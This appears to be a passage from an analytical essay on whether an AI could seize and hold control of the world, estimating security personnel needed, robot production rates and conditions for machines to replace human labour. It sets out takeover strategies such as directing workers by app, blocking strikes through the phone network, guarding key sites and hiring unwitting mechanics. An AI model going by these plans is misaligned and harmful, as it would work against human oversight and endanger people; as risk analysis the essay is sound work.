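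Software such as the IJOP app in Xinjiang and Blue Wolf in the West Bank already directs some people in this way. But the officials and soldiers who use these apps work for governments that can pay, promote and punish them. An AI could pay people with money it had earned, but it would need robots or other people to punish a worker who took out his earpiece.

Singh's account of coups suggests why many workers might obey anyway. A worker who expects everyone else to keep working has little to gain by refusing alone, since the AI can replace him, but refusing is much safer if he expects a general strike. An AI that controlled the phone network could make a strike hard to organize, but it would remain vulnerable to one until it had enough robots to run without the workers.

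### 160 million posts

Holding a hostile world of eight billion people would take 160 million security personnel, at 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. This estimate applies a disputed rule for single countries to the whole planet, so it gives only an order of magnitude. The total depends heavily on the AI's aim and on how many people cooperate.

| Aim | Assumption | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hostile world | 20 per 1,000 | 160 million |
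| The same, with help from local forces | Local people fill nine posts in ten | 16 million |
| Keep order in a world that has surrendered | 2.2 per 1,000, as in occupied Germany | 17.6 million |
| Supervise local officials who keep working | 0.7 per 1,000, as in the American zone | 5.6 million |
| Guard 1,000 key sites | 500 guards at each (invented) | 500,000 |

The world had about five million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is 3 percent of 160 million, and most are arms fixed to production lines, so they couldn't patrol a street.

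Humanoid robots are a closer match for the work, but there are far fewer of them. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports Counterpoint Research's estimate that makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. The counts are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives counts for the first half of the year that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Even the highest count is tiny compared with 160 million.

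A robot that worked around the clock could replace 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so about 38 million robots could fill the 160 million posts. At the third quarter's rate of about 64,000 robots a year, makers would need roughly 600 years to build them.

Growth could shorten that time drastically. If shipments reached 54,000 in 2026 and then doubled every year, makers would have built 38 million robots by the end of 2035. Doubling is plausible for a new industry, and Counterpoint found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier. But growth usually slows as an industry matures. ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) reports a forecast that industrial robot installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, only about 7 percent a year.

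Robots also wear out. If each lasted five years, a fleet of 38 million would need 7.6 million replacements a year, nearly 120 times the current output of humanoids. Many would last much less time in combat.

If local police and soldiers filled nine posts in ten, the AI would need only a tenth as many robots, which would close the gap as effectively as building ten times as many. But the AI would then depend on 144 million people who could refuse to cooperate, so the robots and the remaining staff would have to make them obey.

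The largest reduction in labor comes from guarding only a few key sites, which might be data centers, chip factories, power plants and military headquarters. Filling 500,000 guard jobs would take about 119,000 robots working around the clock, which is less than two years of humanoid production at the current rate.

But guards at 1,000 sites would face attackers who could choose where to strike, as Hamas did along the Gaza barrier, and the sites would need fuel and materials from outside. Karnofsky suggests that an AI headquarters might instead develop enough destructive power to make people hesitate to attack it, as many small countries do. It would then need fewer guards, but it would still need suppliers.

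### Three conditions

Military automation alone would remove the labor barrier only if machines could do the necessary tasks, there were enough of them, and they could keep running without people. The table lists a possible test for each condition.

| Condition | What would show that machines had met it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Robots search buildings, make arrests and hold a hostile district for months with nobody nearby | Robots can fire from a position but can't clear a building |
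| Number | The working fleet is as large as the aim requires, and factories replace its losses | Makers ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year |
| Endurance | Mines, power plants, chip factories and robot factories run for years without staff, including repairs | People still do repairs at every stage |

Sales of humanoid robots are a poor guide to what the robots can do. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that most of the growth in shipments came from service and guide work in places like theme parks and shops, while use in factories and warehouses was still at proof of concept. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* reports that companies bought only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them to generate training data. Carmakers testing them typically used fewer than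 ten each.

A demonstration would not be enough to show that AI could keep itself running without people. Cotra points out that AI could become capable of running every part of its own supply chain while people still maintained the power plants. If those people disappeared, the AI might not be able to build and deploy robots in time to keep the grid running. A convincing test would therefore have to cover real plants over a long period, including unplanned repairs.

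Even an AI that meant to kill people instead of ruling them would have to be able to keep operating without human support. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND lists this ability among four things such an AI would need. It would also have to persuade people to help it beforehand.

If machines met only two of the conditions, an AI would still need people, though perhaps not many. Suppose 38 million capable robots needed one mechanic for every 20. That would take 1.9 million mechanics, or about one in every 4,200 people worldwide. An AI could plausibly hire that many if it were rich and people didn't know what they were working for. If the population were openly hostile, it would also have to guard the mechanics.

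### Competition between states

Rivalry between countries makes all three conditions more likely. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about autonomous weapons at first, then rush to deploy them if they fear a rival will gain an advantage. Governments also want chip factories at home but may not find enough trained workers there, which gives them a reason to automate.

Rivalry also increases the number of robots. ABC Color reports that China installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025. Chinese makers accounted for more than 97 percent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues write that the United States has few, if any, ways to restrict risky robots without weakening its own industry. They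 worry that hostile software could take control of robots already in use, and that dependence on Chinese suppliers would increase this danger.

However, rivalry also divides the robots among several governments. An AI that controlled one country's forces would face the armies of the others, many of which would have robots too. The estimate of 160 million posts is probably too low for such a world, because it comes from campaigns against guerrillas who had no robots.

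Karnofsky doesn't think a balance of power would protect people if the AIs on every side cooperated. People would then face all the rival armies. Forethought also warns that the weapons of many countries or military services could share a weakness if they relied on the same AI developer.

A balance of power could also disappear if one country's industry outgrew everyone else's. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss how authoritarian states might have an advantage in building robots and factories quickly, even if they developed the most advanced AI more slowly. An AI that controlled the leading country's forces would then face much weaker resistance from the rest of the world.
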